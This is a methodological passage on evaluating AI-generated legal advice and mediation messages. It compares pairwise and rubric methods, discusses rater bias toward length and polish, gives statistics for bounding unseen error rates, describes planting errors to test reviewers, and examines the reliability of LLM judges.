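
The choice depends on what the evaluator needs to decide:

| Purpose | Method | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Put a few systems in order | Pairwise comparison | The win rate for every pair, with error margins |
| Find out what a system does badly | Rubric | The results for each criterion |
| Check whether answers are good enough to use | Rubric with fatal errors defined in advance | The share of answers that pass, and why the others failed |
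| Justify a decision to someone it affects | Rubric fixed before marking | The criteria, the evidence for each mark and any later corrections |

A pilot can show whether a rubric suits its purpose. If nearly every answer meets a criterion, that criterion does little to rank them. It may still be essential as a minimum standard, such as stating the right deadline in a client letter. If experts consistently prefer one of two answers but the rubric scores them equally, the evaluator should ask the experts what the rubric missed.

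Many evaluations need both a ranking and a minimum standard. For the picture dispute, mediators could first reject any message that assigns blame or gives legal advice where the rules forbid it. Other mediators, who had not applied those criteria, could then compare the remaining messages in pairs. This is a sensible way to combine the methods, but none of the studies above tested it. The first group would have to agree on what counts as legal advice, and a strict rule could reject a message that a good mediator would send.

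Other hybrids have gaps in their evidence too:

- **Showing raters the rubric before they compare answers.** This gave no benefit over rubric grading when GPT-5 marked law exams. Whether it would help lawyers is an open question, and it might make them overlook the same things the rubric does.
- **Comparing each answer with a fixed anchor and giving a reason for every criterion.** This could combine a ranking with reasons that people can check, but Nagl lists it as untested.
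- **Adding a small overall mark to a rubric.** Nagl suggests allowing up to a tenth of the points for qualities such as a sound but unexpected solution, with a written reason. It still needs testing, and it could bring back some of the inconsistency that the rubric was meant to remove.
- **Writing the rubric from pairwise choices.** Lawyers would compare answers first, and the evaluator would turn their reasons into criteria. Yang and colleagues consider this promising. The evaluator would have to test the criteria on new tasks, because a rubric written to explain one set of choices will naturally fit that set.

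## Checking whether raters reward legal quality or length and polish

A careful lawyer can easily choose between two client letters if one gives the right deadline and the other gives the wrong one. When both letters are competent, the lawyer has to choose based on whatever still differs, which may be length, fluency, confidence or tone. Tan and colleagues had this problem in their mediation experiment, where GPT-4o's messages had no obvious defects and assessing them was therefore "difficult and subjective".

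Polish can also hide errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also skewed their reports of errors. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) valued dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. The density hid contradictions and factual mistakes.

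### Which differences belong to quality

Nagl lists length and surface style among the features that should not affect a legal grade, and cites research in which grades rose with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Handwriting is clearly irrelevant to legal skill, but length is harder to classify. A memo may be longer because it covers an exception that another memo missed, or because it states every conclusion twice.

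Whether tone counts toward quality depends on the task. A soothing tone adds little to a memo about a filing deadline, but calming A and B is part of the mediator's job in the picture dispute.

An evaluator can ask what the reader would lose if only one feature were removed, to decide whether that feature is part of quality or just polish. A client loses nothing when an editor cuts repeated conclusions, but the parties in a mediation might stop talking if the mediator's message lost its calm tone. The evaluator should decide this before seeing any ratings, because afterwards they may be tempted to call a feature "quality" if it helped the preferred system.

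### Making the weaker answer longer

Yang and colleagues had lawyers compare answers written at three levels of quality, but could not at first separate quality from length because a typical "excellent" answer was twice as long as an "intermediate" one. Lawyers chose the better answer 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest, so the size of the difference seemed to matter little. They may still have been responding to which answer was longer.

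The researchers therefore reversed the order of length. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one, which exceeded the "excellent" answer by about as many words as the old version had fallen short. If the "excellent" answer had 1,000 words and the "intermediate" one had 600, the new "intermediate" answer would have about 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, having already judged each pair in its original form:

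| Comparison | Judgments | "Excellent" wins when longer | "Excellent" wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against "intermediate" | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Against "good" | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1).

Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage above chance. They treat the advantage as the sum of two parts, *L* for length and *Q* for everything else, and assume that reversing the length changes only the sign of *L*:

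- "Excellent" answer longer: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- "Excellent" answer shorter: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Solving for *Q* and *L* gives about 7.0 and 13.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. If the answers were equally long, the "excellent" one would win about 57% of the time.

This calculation assumes that being longer helps the "excellent" answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may add useful analysis. If the extra analysis cut *Q* by ten points, the same win rates would put *L* at 8.3 points, or 41% of the original advantage. If padding made the new answers worse and raised *Q* by five points, the share would be 78%.

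Even if the assumption holds, the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%, and it ignores the correlation between judgments on the same task, so the 66% is a rough estimate. The drop in the win rate is much firmer evidence that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on which answer was longer, or on something that came with the extra words.

### Grammar and stock sympathy in mediation

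Tan and colleagues worry that grammar mistakes and their own expectations about tone influenced the ratings of mediators' messages too much, since both might matter little in a real dispute. Grammar is mostly irrelevant to quality here, because a mistake such as a missing "the" does no harm unless it changes the meaning.

GPT-4o's stock phrases are harder to judge. "I completely understand" may reassure A, but B could take it as approval for having just made fun of A. Only the parties' reactions could show whether such a phrase helps, but the experiment had no real parties.

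The separate ratings for understanding, neutrality, empathy and quality of resolution don't show whether raters rewarded quality or length and polish. On every criterion, raters judged GPT-4o's messages as good as the human ones or better in 80% to 96% of disputes. The messages may have been better in every way, but the ratings could also come from a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences the rating of each part. Raters had stated their overall preference first, which makes a halo effect more likely.

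### Lay people choosing between lawyers and ChatGPT

Schneiders and colleagues gave members of the public 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property, with advice from either a lawyer or ChatGPT-4o. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it:

| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
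| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| First, source disclosed | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People clearly preferred ChatGPT's advice when the source was hidden, but when it was disclosed, the preference was small enough to be due to chance. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people who knew the source may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer. But the evidence that disclosure weakened the preference is itself weak, because the statistical test for this effect was only just significant.

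Length can't explain this preference, though it might explain the lawyers' choices in JudgmentBench. ChatGPT's advice averaged only 124 words, while the lawyer-written advice averaged 170. ChatGPT's advice was also harder to read, scoring 72 against 57 on an index of difficulty, and the participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. Evaluators therefore need to check which cues influence raters in their own data instead of assuming that raters always prefer longer answers.

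Nobody checked whether the advice was accurate. In one problem, a man got a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law" after getting stuck on a speed bump. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that Act prohibits. ChatGPT repeated the client's name for the law and confidently described an offence under it. A lay reader is unlikely to notice the difference.

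*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users, found that most of those who got legal advice from AI reported no check before acting on it. The advice seemed credible because of its form.

### Bold text and citations

Large collections of votes can show which features of an answer tend to win. *What Wins a Vote?* analysed 137,293 votes by French chatbot users. It accounted for which model wrote each answer and for other features of style, and found that a typical difference in the amount of bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, which turns an even chance into 52.6%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 16.8%, and greater length by 8.3%.

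Bold text was more strongly linked to winning raters' votes on questions about law and justice. In an analysis that accounted only for formatting, it was associated with 43.9% higher odds of winning on those questions, compared with 22.3% across all topics. For an answer with an otherwise even chance of winning, that means a 59% chance on legal questions and 55% across all topics, though the legal figure comes from far fewer votes.

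Such associations don't prove that formatting influenced the votes, because better models may also structure their answers more clearly. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the website that collected the votes, says that some users may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting. Lawyers who read both drafts closely may be less influenced by these features.

Citations matter more in law, because a reader may take them as proof that the writer did the research. *Search Arena* (2025) collected public votes on models that search the web and found that users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. In *SciArena* (2025), trained researchers compared answers to scientific questions. They rewarded citations that supported the answer and penalised those that were irrelevant or contradicted it.

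*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. The researchers who voted slightly preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall, and length had no clear effect. The original SciArena analysis had found a slight preference for more citations, so the result for citations depends partly on which other features the analysis includes.

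These results suggest that expertise and access to the sources make raters less likely to reward surface features. But SciArena also standardised the format of its answers, which may have helped as much. Expertise alone is not enough, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench were experts too.

### Five checks

Randomising which answer appears first takes almost no effort and is worth doing. Position had little average effect in two groups: the first answer won 49.94% of the time among the French users and 49.2% among the SciArena researchers. But lawyers reading long memos may behave differently, and an average can hide raters who favour opposite positions.

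If position does matter, the evaluator can add an order term to the Bradley-Terry model, as *DIAL* (2026) does for LLM judges. Suppose draft A beats draft B 70% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. The order term accounts for the difference, and the model estimates that A would win about 65% of the time if position had no effect. The order has to vary, because if A always comes first, the evaluator can't separate the effect of its quality from that of its position. Showing each rater both orders doubles the work, and the rater may remember the first choice.

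Evaluators can match the length and format of answers before raters see them. SciArena asked its models for plain text, then used another language model to make the formatting consistent. This is cheap, but a model that edits a legal answer can change its meaning, so a lawyer should check a sample of the edited answers.

Matching answers on length and format can also remove real quality. Schneiders and colleagues decided against equalising length and complexity because it would have distorted the advice each source naturally gives. If a client would normally receive six pages with headings, a test on 500 words of plain text doesn't measure the quality of what the client would receive. It is safer to test some tasks in both the natural and the matched form.

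A statistical adjustment avoids editing the answers but has the same weakness. On the French site's live ranking, adjusting for style moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. Yet *What Wins a Vote?* found no evidence that adjusted rankings agree better with independent tests of ability, and recommends publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

**Reversing the suspected cue** is the strongest of the five checks because it changes the cue instead of just observing it. But at the original median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, 300 new judgments take almost ten hours of lawyers' time, in addition to the work of producing the answers.

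Small edits to existing answers are better than new answers, which are more likely to differ in ways other than the cue being tested. For the mediation experiment, an editor could correct the grammar in the human messages and have new raters repeat the comparison. If GPT-4o's win rate fell from 72% to 60%, grammar would explain a good part of its advantage. A separate test should remove the stock phrases from GPT-4o's messages, and a mediator should check that the edits don't change the substance.

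**Evaluators can ask raters to guess the author** of each answer to check whether blinding worked. Each guess takes seconds, and there is evidence that failed blinding matters. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels bias people's judgments of fallacies more than they bias language models' judgments.

In the guessing experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, a participant given one piece of advice from a lawyer and one from ChatGPT had about a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer. These participants had not rated the advice itself, so nobody could check whether people who recognised ChatGPT's advice rated it differently. Asking raters to guess the source after they have rated the answers allows that check, but a rater who thinks models write well may attribute an answer to a model *because* it seems better.

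One check is to **collect written reasons** for raters' choices. Writing a reason can take longer than making the choice, and may push raters towards the answer that is easiest to justify. The reasons may also be wrong. Hou and colleagues point out that raters may not know why they preferred an answer. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators who gave identical scores explained them differently.

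The evaluator can still use raters' stated reasons to decide what to check. For example, if raters keep writing "more thorough", the evaluator can count the legal issues in each answer. If the preferred answers are longer but cover no more issues, the raters probably rewarded length.

### Why agreement is not enough

Raters who share a preference for length will agree with one another, and recruiting more of them narrows the margin of error without making the result more valid. The lawyers in JudgmentBench agreed with the majority of their colleagues about which quality level was better in 66.2% of cases. In SciArena, a second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time, and experts who judged the same answers again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time. These figures show that the experts' preferences were stable, but a stable preference for polish would also produce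 them.

Evaluators can also have people without legal training judge the same pairs. If they produce the same ranking as the lawyers, the lawyers' choices may not have depended on legal knowledge, but this isn't conclusive because lay readers can also recognise clear reasoning. The most informative pairs are those in which the more polished answer is legally worse, such as a plain letter with the right deadline and a fluent one with the wrong deadline. If lawyers choose the plain letter and lay readers choose the fluent one, the lawyers are using knowledge that the lay readers lack.

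## Looking for errors when none are obvious

Raters can prefer one fluent answer to another without noticing a serious mistake in either, so someone has to look for mistakes directly. In the mediation experiment, Tan and colleagues checked all 50 of GPT-4o's messages for hallucinations and harmful statements and found none. They warn that this doesn't guarantee safe messages in larger trials or real use. If 2% of messages had such problems, a sample of 50 would still contain none about 36% of the time.

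### What 50 clean answers can rule out

If 2% of GPT-4o's messages contained an error that the reviewers could detect, 50 messages would still have a 36% chance of containing none (0.98^50). The usual *95% upper bound* is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − rate)^50 = 0.05, so rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%

The experiment is therefore compatible with detectable errors in as many as one message in 17. Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives nearly the same bound, 6%.

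This bound covers only errors that the reviewers would have noticed. If they catch half of all errors, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 11.6%. The reviewers had no mediation training and could easily have missed errors that a mediator would see.

To show that the rate of detectable errors is below 1%, reviewers must check 299 answers and find no errors. If they catch only half of all errors, they must check 598 answers and find none to show that the total error rate is below 1%. A single error found among the 299 raises the upper bound on the detectable error rate to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the tested disputes are a random sample of those the system will handle, which 50 invented disputes are not.

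### Errors that survive in fluent work

Someone loses a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A client who relied on the answer on day 35 would wrongly give up the appeal. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives this example and argues that evaluators should check whether an authority supports the claim for the particular client, place and date.

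AI answers can cite a **real authority that doesn't support the point** far more often than an invented one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. Of these, 45.2% pointed to a real but wrong provision and only 1.6% to one that doesn't exist, so checking only whether the provision exists would have missed about 97% of the bad citations. GPT-5.4 was correct in 90.3% of its citations, compared with 23.1% for the weakest model.

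Many published hallucination rates leave these errors out. For example, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found that 6.57% of the citations GPT-5.1 produced for legal documents were hallucinated. They counted only cases that don't exist or whose name and reference don't match, and they call the figure a lower bound.

An **omitted issue** is harder to see because everything the answer does cover can be correct. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen et al., 2026) tested 13 models with search tools on 413 research questions written by practising lawyers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points but gave a fully correct answer, with valid sources, to only 42.9% of the questions. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers failed to meet at least one of the most important requirements. This figure is not purely a rate of omission, because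 some of those answers reached a wrong conclusion instead of leaving something out.

Answers can also fail to analyse the facts. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts commented on 104 answers and criticised weak application of the law to the facts in 28% to 36% of them, depending on the prompt. Supplying the relevant statutes cut complaints about missing or wrong statutes from 34% to 17%, but barely changed complaints about weak application.

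A **wrong assumption about jurisdiction or date** produces an answer that is correct in another jurisdiction or was correct in the past. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked three models which article contains a given rule. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the EU's data protection law and 6.5% to 40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes an exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine a month after o3's training data ended.

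Search tools seem to help with dates, since questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law were about as hard as the average in the tests by Drozdov and colleagues. Questions that required reconciling several authorities were harder, with 20.4% of answers fully correct, compared with 29.9% for the rest. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a blind test of products from July 2025, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

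**Misplaced confidence** means stating an unsettled or unchecked point as if it were certain. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a "high-confidence error rate" of up to 31.7% on Indian contract law, and particular difficulty with a statute that changed in 2018. Confidence can be an error even when the prediction turns out to be right. A lawyer who tells A that a court will certainly order B to delete the picture has given bad advice if the law was unclear, even if A wins.

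**Subtle partiality** matters most in mediation, where a message can favour one side without saying anything false. GPT-4o's replacement-image message included a promise that A "won't feel embarrassed" if B posts something else. This treats A's complaint as a matter of feelings, and the message never mentions deleting the picture. Mediators could reasonably disagree about whether this is partial, but evaluators who check only for hallucinations and harm would not consider the question.

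Raters in the mediation experiment compared the neutrality of the two messages, but that comparison doesn't show how often either one was partial. An evaluator could instead count the requests to A and to B in each message, and how many of each party's concerns are acknowledged. An evaluator could also swap the labels A and B, or change who speaks first, and see whether the model's message then favors a different party.

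### How often lawyers notice

There is much less evidence on finding errors that aren't obvious than on how often models make errors. Williams points out that safe reliance on legal AI depends on how often errors happen, how severe they are and how likely someone is to catch them, and that existing studies measure only the first.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking an AI research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool may give a plausible answer and cite a real case that doesn't support it, which a lawyer would discover only by reading the case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Whoever filed the documents missed those errors, but some filers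 had no lawyer, and nobody knows how many errors lawyers caught before filing.

Two trials suggest that law students can miss errors that AI introduces into their work. In one, which LLRX summarises, 127 students did legal tasks with different tools. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview produced better analysis but let hallucinations into their work, while those whose tool retrieved legal sources had about as many hallucinations as students without AI. In the other, which Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes, about 100 students revised their own memos with AI, and some of the stronger memos got worse. These students may not have noticed that a revision was wrong, but practising lawyers might do better.

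The most direct evidence comes from a small check in *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026). Three legal analysts judged whether citations, some genuine and some altered, supported the text. Their verdicts matched the intended labels 88% of the time for 23 citations from court opinions and 84% of the time for 23 from briefs. However, the analysts knew which citation to judge, while a lawyer reviewing a long memo first has to decide which citations to open.

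### Checking claims against their sources

Reading an answer from start to finish rewards fluency, so it is better to take it apart. The following procedure adapts the one that Taranukhin and Shwartz propose:

1. **List the claims that matter.** A claim matters if the reader might act differently were it false, as with a deadline, a right or a remedy.
2. **Open the authority behind each claim**, in the version in force on the relevant date. If the answer cites nothing, find the authority it relies on.
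3. **Label the support.** The source may support the claim directly, by inference or only in part. It may also contradict the claim, not address it, or not apply because of the place, date or stage of the case. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not "your appeal is due in 30 days".
4. **List what is missing.** The reviewer should write down the issues *before* reading the answer because, as Williams notes, nothing in an answer points to what it leaves out.

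The fourth step needs its own score. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) split an answer about a contract's payment terms into separate points. Two were correct and relevant, and one was irrelevant. The answer also omitted the supplier's right to suspend services if the customer paid late. It scores 100% for correctness (correct points divided by correct plus incorrect points) but 67% for completeness (correct points divided by correct plus missing points).

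Checking sources also finds errors that a rubric misses. In the study by Drozdov and colleagues, 4.3% of answers met every criterion but failed because a cited web address was invalid or didn't lead to the claimed authority.

Models can do some of the work of checking whether a cited decision supports a claim. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the full text of New York court decisions and asked whether each decision supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. The best models were right up to 97% of the time, but models were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. Another model wrote the test claims according to set patterns, so claims in real drafts may be harder to check.

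### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Finding no errors means little unless the evaluator knows what share of errors the reviewers tend to catch. The evaluator can measure this by taking answers that experts have already checked, adding one known error to each, mixing them with the real answers and counting how many of the added errors the reviewers report. Nagl describes a similar practice in high-stakes exams, where organisers hide scripts with known scores among the real ones to catch graders whose strictness has drifted.

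A mediator could plant errors in the mediation messages by inserting a false statement of law into some, blaming B in others and deleting the acknowledgement of A's concern from the rest. Planted errors are especially useful when real ones are rare. Enguehard and colleagues had so few wrong answers from models that they wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong ones by hand to test their method.

The planted errors have to be hard enough to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers, and the AI systems found the first set too easily. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100 new errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. Legal reviewers may behave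 differently, but the result is a good reason to plant omissions as well as false statements.

Detection rates need reporting by type of error, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Verma tested 14 model configurations on altered citations, giving them the cited text, and Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 with search tools on altered briefs:

| Planted error | Checker | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
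| Unrelated case | 14 configurations | 93% to 100% |
| Right case, wrong page, in court opinions | 14 configurations | 37% to 61% |
| Right case, wrong page, in briefs | 14 configurations | 52% to 83% |
| Right case, wrong page | GPT-5 with search | 52.8% |
| Misstated content of a case | GPT-5 with search | 83.2% |
| Altered quotation | GPT-5 with search | 95.2% |

A wrong page number may be harmless, but a model's failure to notice it can suggest that the model didn't check the source properly. Verma found that models often accepted a page because it discussed the same topic as the claim, without checking whether it supported the claim. Newer models may do better.

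Evaluators should count false alarms too. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% of the wrong pages but also flagged 13% of the valid citations. If five of a brief's 100 citations had wrong pages, the model would catch three of them and raise about 12 false alarms. A lawyer who has to check 15 warnings to find three errors may soon stop reading them.

Reviewers should have to name each error, because a reviewer can avoid an error without noticing it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models played judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings but openly corrected it in only 9%, or 25% when the prompt stated their duty to do so. In most rulings, nobody could tell whether the model had spotted the error or ignored that part of the argument.

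The detection rate is also uncertain. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound from the 50 mediation messages would rise to about 21%. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to show that a review is very poor, but too few to confirm that it is good. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than models' real errors.

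### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose the first reviewer finds eight errors in a set of client letters and the second finds six, with four in common. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's eight, which suggests a detection rate of one half. If the six errors are half of the total, there are 12:

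estimated total = 8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The two reviewers found ten different errors between them (8 + 6 − 4), so an estimated two remain unseen. Before the calculation, someone has to confirm that all ten are real errors and decide which descriptions refer to the same one. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough, and it can't be calculated at all if the reviewers found no errors in common.

The method assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't make the other any more or less likely to find it. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose the letters also contain eight omissions that neither reviewer would notice. The reviewers would still find eight and six errors with four in common, and the estimate would still be 12, although the true total would be 20. **Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low**, and fluent legal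 work is likely to contain the kinds of errors that both reviewers miss.

Planted errors can reveal this problem. If each reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors and their misses are unrelated, they should miss about five of the same errors. If they miss nine of the same errors, they share a blind spot. They would also have caught nine of the same errors, so the formula would estimate about 11 errors (10 × 10 / 9) instead of 20.

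Reviewers should therefore have different training and habits. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers and found no additional errors, so running the same model twice is a poor substitute for using different reviewers. However, the reviewers must look for the same kinds of error. If one checks only citations and the other mainly checks strategy, they may have just one error in common, and the estimate would jump to 48.

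### Why preferences hide rare disasters

Suppose a model's answer is one unit better than a lawyer's in 75% of cases and one unit worse in the other 25%. The average gain is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 units per answer, or 50 units per hundred answers. If the model also makes one extra severe error per hundred answers, and that error does 50 units of harm, the gain disappears. If the error does 200 units of harm, the harm is four times the gain.

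The win rate would hardly show this. Even if every rater spotted the severe error and it turned a win into a loss, the win rate would fall only from 75% to 74%. Raters may also miss the error. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an LLM judge that missed fundamental errors in Polish exam judgments. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer helps only a little, because a five-point scale can't record that one mistake is 50 times as bad as another.

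Human answers don't always contain fewer severe errors than the model's, as the contracts professors' harm flags showed. Reviewers should search both sets of answers equally hard, because the important measure is the difference in severe errors between the model and the realistic alternative.

Evaluators should therefore define severe errors before the review starts and report them separately from preferences. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest a useful rule for legal advice: an answer gets no credit for its handling of a high-risk question if it presents an unsupported deadline, eligibility rule or custody consequence as settled law. A mediation service could also count an answer as a severe error if it reveals what one party said in confidence, or urges someone who reports threats to meet the other party.

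For each system, the evaluator should publish the number of severe errors, the number of answers checked, the upper bound on the severe error rate and the share of planted severe errors that reviewers caught. The number of answers to check depends on how large a loss a severe error would cause. In the example above, the break-even rate is one extra severe error per hundred answers. If the lawyer made no severe errors and the reviewers missed none, 299 model answers without a severe error would be enough. If a severe error caused a loss of 500 units, the break-even rate would be one in a thousand, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 such answers.

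## Using a language model as the judge

Few evaluators can pay lawyers to check 3,000 answers, so many use an LLM judge instead. The legal research test by Drozdov and colleagues averages 9.4 criteria per question, so marking 13 models on all its questions took about 50,000 pass-or-fail decisions. An LLM judge can make that many decisions, but someone still has to check whether they are right.

### What the judge receives

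LLM judges differ mainly in what they receive along with the task:

| Set-up | What the judge receives | In the picture dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The answer and one expert-written answer | The message about the law, as the standard for the replacement-image message |
| General criteria | The answer and a list of qualities that suits any task | "Score neutrality, empathy and clarity from 1 to 5" |
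| Task-specific rubric | The answer and criteria written for this task | "Two points for acknowledging A's concern about the picture" |
| Pairwise comparison | Two answers, sometimes with a reference or rubric | "Which message would you rather send to A and B now?" |

General criteria take the least effort because they need no expert work on each task, but on their own they can fail badly. Nagl describes open models that graded German criminal-law exams without a sample solution or a rubric, and their grades barely correlated with human grades. Nagl also cites research in which judges without a reference agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves, which makes such judges least reliable on the hard questions where evaluators most need them.

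Expert material usually brings a model's grades closer to those of human graders. In another German study that Nagl reviews, GPT-5's agreement with human graders rose from a weighted kappa of 0.58 to 0.91 on a public-law exam when it had both the sample solution and the grading scheme. On a criminal-law exam, it rose from 0.31 to 0.60. But the public-law exam had only 16 scripts, and the same material made GPT-5.1 agree less with the graders.

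In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models recovered the intended order of quality better by comparing pairs of answers than by using rubrics. But pairwise judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the evaluator should show them every pair in both orders, which costs much less with a model than with a lawyer. Judges can also recognise and favour their own writing, according to research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), so the judge should not come from the same family as the models it marks.

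### Splitting an answer into separate points

LeMAJ, the method that Enguehard and colleagues developed at the contract-software company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, needs no reference answer. The judge receives a contract, a question about it and an answer, and then works through four steps:

1. It splits the answer into points that each make one assertion.
2. It labels a point "incorrect" if it contains a factual error or something invented.
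3. It labels each remaining point "correct" if it helps to answer the question, and "irrelevant" if it doesn't.
4. It adds any important point that the answer left out and labels it "missing".

A program uses the labels to calculate correctness and completeness, as in the earlier payment-terms example, and precision (correct points divided by correct plus irrelevant points). LeMAJ's relevance score combines precision and completeness as 2 × precision × completeness / (precision + completeness). For the payment-terms answer, precision, completeness and relevance are all 67%.

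Enguehard and colleagues compared these scores with lawyers' ratings. They did the same for two standard judges that used the same model, one for correctness and one for relevance:

| Correlation with lawyers | Robin AI's contracts | LegalBench contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Correctness, standard judge | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Relevance, LeMAJ | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Relevance, standard judge | 0.00 | 0.08 |

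LeMAJ is clearly better than the standard judges, but only one of its four correlations is high. That one comes from the set that includes 20 faulty answers the researchers wrote by hand. The paper also reports that LeMAJ's correctness scores matched the lawyers' for 88% of the answers in this set, after rounding. However, 150 of the 170 answers were unaltered and nearly all correct, so a judge that called every answer correct would have done about as well.

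LeMAJ's most common mistake was leniency about missing detail, which accounted for 90 of the 212 labelling errors the team reviewed. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, labelled at most three points incorrect before the team trained it for the task, although lawyers had found 24 in the same answers.

The method may be more useful as an aid to human raters. Two lawyers agreed about correctness on 77% of answers when they rated each answer as a whole, and on 88% when they labelled LeMAJ's points. Some of the gain may come from replacing a five-point scale with simpler labels. Agreement about relevance rose only from 53% to 54%, so splitting an answer up did little to help the lawyers agree on what a client needs to know. It would help even less with the picture dispute, where no document settles whether a replacement image is a good idea.

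### Missing errors that should fail an answer

The worst failure comes from the Polish exam for members of the board that hears public procurement appeals. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis but still gave high marks to three model-written judgments that the exam committee had failed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* compares its marks with the committee's:

| Author of the judgment | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
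|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave all three judgments zero for legal provisions because they misapplied the law, cited irrelevant provisions or offered no real interpretation. GPT-4o gave them nearly full marks. The scores for language were much closer, with GPT-4o giving each judgment 8 out of 10 and the committee giving 7, 7 and 3. One committee member said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

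GPT-4o put only five points between the best and worst judgments, while the committee put 29, and GPT-4o chose a different winner. Subtracting 50 points from every GPT-4o mark wouldn't correct either difference.

The study covers only three judgments on one case, and GPT-4o is an old model. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher. But the committee could name specific errors, such as citing a provision that doesn't exist, so prejudice is unlikely to explain most of the gap of 51 to 77 points.

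### Reproducing only the majority view

A model judge can also go wrong where experts legitimately disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 essay answers. Each examiner and model received the question, the official marking rules and a reference solution with each answer.

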